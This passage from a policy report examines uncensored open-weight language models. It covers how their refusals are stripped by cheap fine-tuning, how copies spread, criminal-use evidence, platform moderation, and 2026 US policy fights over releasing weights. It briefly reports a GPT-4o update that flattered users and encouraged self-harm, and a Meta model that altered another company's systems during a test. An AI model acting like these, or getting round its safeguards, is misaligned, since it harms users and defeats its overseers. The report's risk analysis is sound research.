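An original uncensored model is often too large for a home computer, so other people compress it by storing each weight less precisely and publish the smaller version under their own accounts. According to 10a Labs, each original has 2.4 such copies on average. The copies are unevenly distributed, with one maker's 192 originals accounting for about 1,800 of the 8,164.

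Deleting an original uncensored model removes only its page on one platform. Compressed copies are complete models that run without the original, and the people who publish them usually have no connection with its maker. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that published originals and 1,011 that published copies. Only 24 percent of the accounts that published originals also published copies. Lin and colleagues found about a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. Deletion also doesn't affect files that people have already downloaded.

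10a Labs cites an account with 936 copies that disappeared from the platform after the survey, along with its models. The company says these models persist elsewhere as further copies, but gives no count. That is very likely true of popular models, but some obscure ones may be gone.

Compressing uncensored models is concentrated in far fewer hands than making them. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies, so removing those accounts would have more effect than pursuing hundreds of makers. The effect might not last, because the work is largely automatic and others could take it up. At least one of the three also compresses thousands of ordinary models, which many people use for harmless purposes.

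### What people build with them

It is hard to know how people use uncensored models because the models run on private computers, as WNYC notes in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Researchers have mostly studied published applications built on these models.

10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on a popular code-sharing site. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16 percent each. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The rise began before the single-command program appeared and coincided with software that made uncensored models easier to install. Convenience seems to have mattered more to developers than the number of models available.

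The survey classed 25 percent of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A single AI classifier sorted them, and no human checked a sample to measure its errors. The malicious class covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the lack of safeguards, which is not necessarily criminal. The survey reports no harmless class, although a program that summarises documents on someone's own computer might well belong in one.

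In a human review, two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues examined 229 applications from the same kind of source and judged only 14, or 6 percent, to be malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, and none was for hacking. The samples come from different periods and the definitions differ, so the 6 percent figure does not correct the 25 percent figure, but the gap is a good reason not to treat 25 percent as a crime rate.

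Lin and colleagues found more cause for concern among services that anyone can use through a website. Of 52 that ran on uncensored models, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and journalists had reported that it offered scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children. The service prohibits such scenarios, but some users evade its rules.

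### Evidence of criminal use

Much of what Lin and colleagues call cybercrime is erotic writing about adults, which is legal in many countries. They also collected 16,106 posts from three underground forums, but only 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and the other 12 gave advice on building one at home instead of paying for a criminal chatbot. The posts show that some criminals are interested in uncensored models, but not that anyone used one to commit an offence or that it worked better than other tools.

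Several of the advertised applications claimed to use GPT-J, a 2021 model that had no safety training to remove. Criminals could therefore have obtained a model without refusals before the experiments of 2023, though it would have been far weaker than those available now.

The security company ThreatDown found in August 2026 that one chatbot sold to criminals ran on a closed model. Criminals can therefore sometimes get what they want without a model's weights, although one product does not show which kind of model they prefer. The best-supported conclusion is that some people on criminal forums advertise and recommend tools built on open models. Nobody has measured how many offences depended on a model with its refusals removed.

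### The hosting platform's policy

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models. WNYC notes that the models and the programs for making them are available on mainstream websites, although one of the members, Andy Ogles, spoke of a "black market" after the demonstration. Access to them therefore depends partly on how those websites apply their own rules.

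The largest platform wrote its rules partly in response to earlier disputes, including one in 2022 over GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive internet forum. Tech Policy Press' *AI's content moderation moment is here* describes how the platform expanded its code of conduct and published content guidelines that set out developers' responsibilities for high-risk material.

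A model is harder to moderate than a post or a video. A moderator can judge a video by watching it, but the same model can write both a crime novel and a working scam, and its description may mention neither. Lin and colleagues estimated that just installing a model to test it takes at least ten minutes, and by June 2024 the platform hosted about 700,000 models. Casper and colleagues observe that hosting platforms can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

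The platform has relied on its users to report problems. Lin and colleagues think that uploading uncensored models breaks the platform's content policy, but they found that only 16.5 percent of the models they identified carried its label for content unsuitable for some audiences. They recommended that the platform look for such models itself. The label is at most a warning, and models that carry it remain available.

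By November 2026 enforcement was still patchy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up. Stokel-Walker argues that how the platform follows its own policy is a more pressing question because of its purchase by the chipmaker Nvidia. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, told him that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Kurtz was as concerned about capability as about refusals, and said that open-weight models are now almost as good as the best closed ones.

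## What removable refusals mean for releasing model weights

The experiments of October 2023 suggest that a developer should decide whether to publish a model based on what the model can do without its refusals. Fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply, and the developer can neither recall published weights nor see what people do with them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) start from much the same facts and conclude that current rules are not equipped for the risks.

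### Testing the argument

The evidence that refusals can be removed is strong, but people disagree about how much this matters. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that fine-tuning can strip safeguards from closed models too. He argues that developers should include safeguards even if some users will remove them. Refusals are worth having because many people use a model as its developer released it. But they do little to stop someone determined to misuse the model, so they should count for little when a developer estimates the worst harm a release could cause.

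The claim that nobody can recall published weights is also correct, with one qualification. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, in the same way. Casper and colleagues report that people download it more than 3 million times a month from one platform.

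However, governments can still make a published model harder to get. MacCarthy notes that people usually download weights from a hosting platform or run them on rented cloud servers, and US law applies to the companies that provide these services. Restrictions on these companies work best for the largest models. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. A ban would do little to stop people using a small model that thousands already have on their own computers.

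If publication is permanent, developers have to test the model first. Casper and colleagues also suggest staged release, in which a developer offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and publishes the weights later. Tests should cover what downloaders could train the model to do, as well as what it can already do without refusals. Judging a release also requires checking what help people can already get elsewhere, because a dangerous ability matters less if the same help is available.

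### Marginal risk and ordinary crime

Defenders of open release therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Without the new model, a criminal can still get help from search engines, older uncensored models and closed models that sometimes fail to refuse.

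Releasing model weights probably makes little difference to much ordinary crime. A language model can write a fluent scam message, but so can many fraudsters, and a closed model may write one too, because a scam can look like normal business correspondence. The fraudster still has to reach victims, win their trust and collect the money without being caught. Simple malware circulated long before chatbots, and an attacker still has to get it onto someone's computer. There is little evidence that criminals use uncensored models, which is consistent with a small marginal risk, but there would also be little evidence if nobody could observe that use.

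A criminal who runs an uncensored model needs no account that a provider could suspend, leaves no record with a provider, and can produce many messages cheaply. Any added harm from fraud may therefore come more from the number of attempts than from the quality of each one. No research on uncensored models has measured this.

The marginal risk from releasing model weights can be large for an ordinary crime, as it is with image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That finding does not apply to language models and fraud, but it is a good reason to assess each crime separately.

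Marginal risk also depends on what a new model is compared with. If developers compare each new model only with the models already available, every release may look almost harmless while the total risk grows. Ten releases that each raised the rate of some crime by a further 5 percent would together raise it by about 63 percent. A government therefore has reason to care about the total increase even if each developer can truthfully say that its own model changes little.

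### What openness offers

The benefits of releasing weights are easier to observe than these risks. Published weights let outsiders study a model directly. Casper and colleagues cite the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the best of its time. Much of the research on how refusals work inside a model also needed access to weights.

Open models help competition, since most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to build a leading model from scratch, as an article in Just Security argues. They also help with privacy. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) notes that a bank can run a downloaded model on its own machines and keep control of its customers' data.

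The argument that open models help defence is more contested. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Defenders of computer systems gain from models they can adapt and run privately, but so do attackers, and which side gains more may differ between hacking and biology.

Most of these benefits do not require the most capable model, so they are a strong reason to publish models whose dangerous abilities are modest, but a weaker reason to publish a company's newest model.

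### Why capability changes the answer

A model that knows little is of little use to a criminal, with or without refusals. In 2025, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI measured how this changes with size. For *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, its researchers compared five Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, before and after removing their refusals. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. They then turned some of the dangerous questions into open requests to see whether the models would comply, and combined the two results:

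effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Suppose a small model answers 40 percent of the questions correctly and a large one 80 percent, and that removing refusals raises compliance from 5 to 90 percent in both. The score, accuracy times compliance, rises from 0.02 to 0.36 for the small model and from 0.04 to 0.72 for the large one. The Llama models followed this pattern. The larger ones had more knowledge and kept it when they lost their refusals, so the difference between a model's scores before and after removal, which FAR.AI calls the safety gap, widened with size.

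This result follows partly from the formula. Once a model complies with nearly everything, its score roughly equals its accuracy, so a widening gap mostly means that larger models know more chemistry. This still matters for a release decision, because removing refusals exposes more knowledge in a large model than in a small one. But the experiment measured only what a release could expose, which is one part of marginal risk. Its multiple-choice questions do not show whether someone could carry out the work, and it did not compare the models with a textbook or a search engine.

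In biology, attackers may lack expertise that a capable model could supply. MacCarthy recounts a demonstration in which an uncensored Chinese model answered a question about making a dangerous virus to start a pandemic. He does not say whether the answer was correct, so the demonstration shows only that the model did not refuse. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. On some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, models now outperform experts with doctorates. They call for uplift studies, which come closest to measuring marginal risk directly because they compare what people achieve with and without a model.

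How much an open-weight release adds to the risk of large cyberattacks depends partly on how many software flaws defenders have repaired by the time of the release. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Defenders with access to closed models can use those months to find and repair flaws.

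### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One technical response is to filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the pre-training data. If a model never learned the subject, removing its refusals exposes much less, and an attacker also has to supply the knowledge.

Bengio and colleagues consider filtering training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion weights on data without material relevant to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material. They could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool, so filtering does not help much when the information is easy to find. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed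 many harmless documents.

Filtering training data works best for technical knowledge that most other writing does not contain. It is less suited to fraud, because a convincing scam draws on politeness, persuasion and some familiarity with how banks write to customers, all of which a model learns from ordinary text. A developer could delete every known scam email and the model could still write one, while deleting everything useful to a fraudster would ruin the model for office work. Casper and colleagues report a similar pattern in the research, where filtering has produced durable safeguards for whole scientific fields, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or refusal, nor for very narrow scientific topics.

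Hacking lies between biology and fraud because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how useful filtering is there. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective.

### Making removal harder

A second response is to train a model so that its safeguards survive later fine-tuning. A common approach simulates the attack during training. In outline, the developer looks for weights θ that

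minimise L(θ) + λ · H(A(θ))

where L measures errors on ordinary tasks, A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, H measures how harmful the attacked model is, and λ sets how much the developer cares about that harm. The difficulty is that a real attacker need not use an attack the developer simulated, and other researchers have soon broken even the best of these defences.

Casper and colleagues conclude that tamper resistance can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous. That may not be enough for ordinary crime. A defence that raised the cost of Volkov's $2.50 procedure a hundredfold would bring it to only $250, and only one person would have to pay it. A high cost helps more when few people have both the skill and the motive, as with biological weapons.

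### Testing the worst version first

A third response is to leave the model unchanged and test what altered copies can do before deciding whether to publish it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained internal copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. These copies performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. They may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish gpt-oss.

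OpenAI's test is close to the one that the argument from irreversibility requires, and it also addresses marginal risk because it includes a comparison with existing models. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, later attackers may have better methods, and the test did not measure help with fraud. Bengio and colleagues still listed such testing as a research priority in July 2026.

### The dispute of July 2026

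Early policy was fairly favourable to open weights. A US government agency consulted the public on their risks and benefits in early 2024, and that July it advised monitoring them instead of restricting them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 export rule that covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded published ones. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties, except for the most capable ones, which it classes as posing systemic risk.

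The dispute intensified in July 2026 after reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. On 24 July, technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter urging the government not to impose broad restrictions on open models. The letter initially had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026), and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft. The signatories argued that open models widen access and give users more control.

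Some people accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risks come from models pursuing unintended goals). He also wanted tighter controls on chips for China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

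Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and control, but he did not agree that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. His concern is a plausible reason for testing, though it has little bearing on fraud or simple malware.

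Critics suspected a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thinks such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies from competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, called the position defensible in principle but noted that it also suits a well-funded laboratory. Safety advocates had the opposite complaint in October, after the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

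Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the details of mandatory testing, especially what a model must do to pass. Hardly any open-weight model would pass a test that required its refusals to survive fine-tuning. If the test instead measured dangerous capability with refusals removed, many would probably pass, including some that can write convincing scams.

### The American review framework

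In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which the government would test advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release. On 4 August, officials showed it to AI companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covered only closed-source models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption for open models as applying to those made by US companies. The framework was never likely to reach Chinese developers, because participation is voluntary.

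The exemption is hard to reconcile with the reasons for testing. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test that went wrong. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and he saw no sense in excusing that version from review for that reason. If anything, testing before release is more valuable when the weights will be published, because they can't be recalled afterward.

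The exemption may not have lasted. PYMNTS, citing WIRED, reported on 13 August that the White House was preparing to include open models in the framework once they reached the level of the most advanced models. The government had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether the exemption remained.

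### Export controls, free speech and new bills

A government that wants to do more than test models faces practical and constitutional obstacles. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish. He reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. No developer could obey such an order for weights that people have already downloaded. Controls imposed before publication avoid this problem, but an article in Just Security objects that checking every recipient would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse.

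Legal commentators disagree about whether publishing weights counts as speech under the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it generally does not, because weights mainly give instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to one another. Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models are built from expression and deserve the strongest protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unclear but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. That seems prudent, since a court could otherwise strike the system down after developers and regulators had come to rely on it.

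Congress had not settled the rules for releasing model weights by early December 2026. A Senate draft reported in September would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November, three House members outlined a bill with emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), did not mention open weights. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries.
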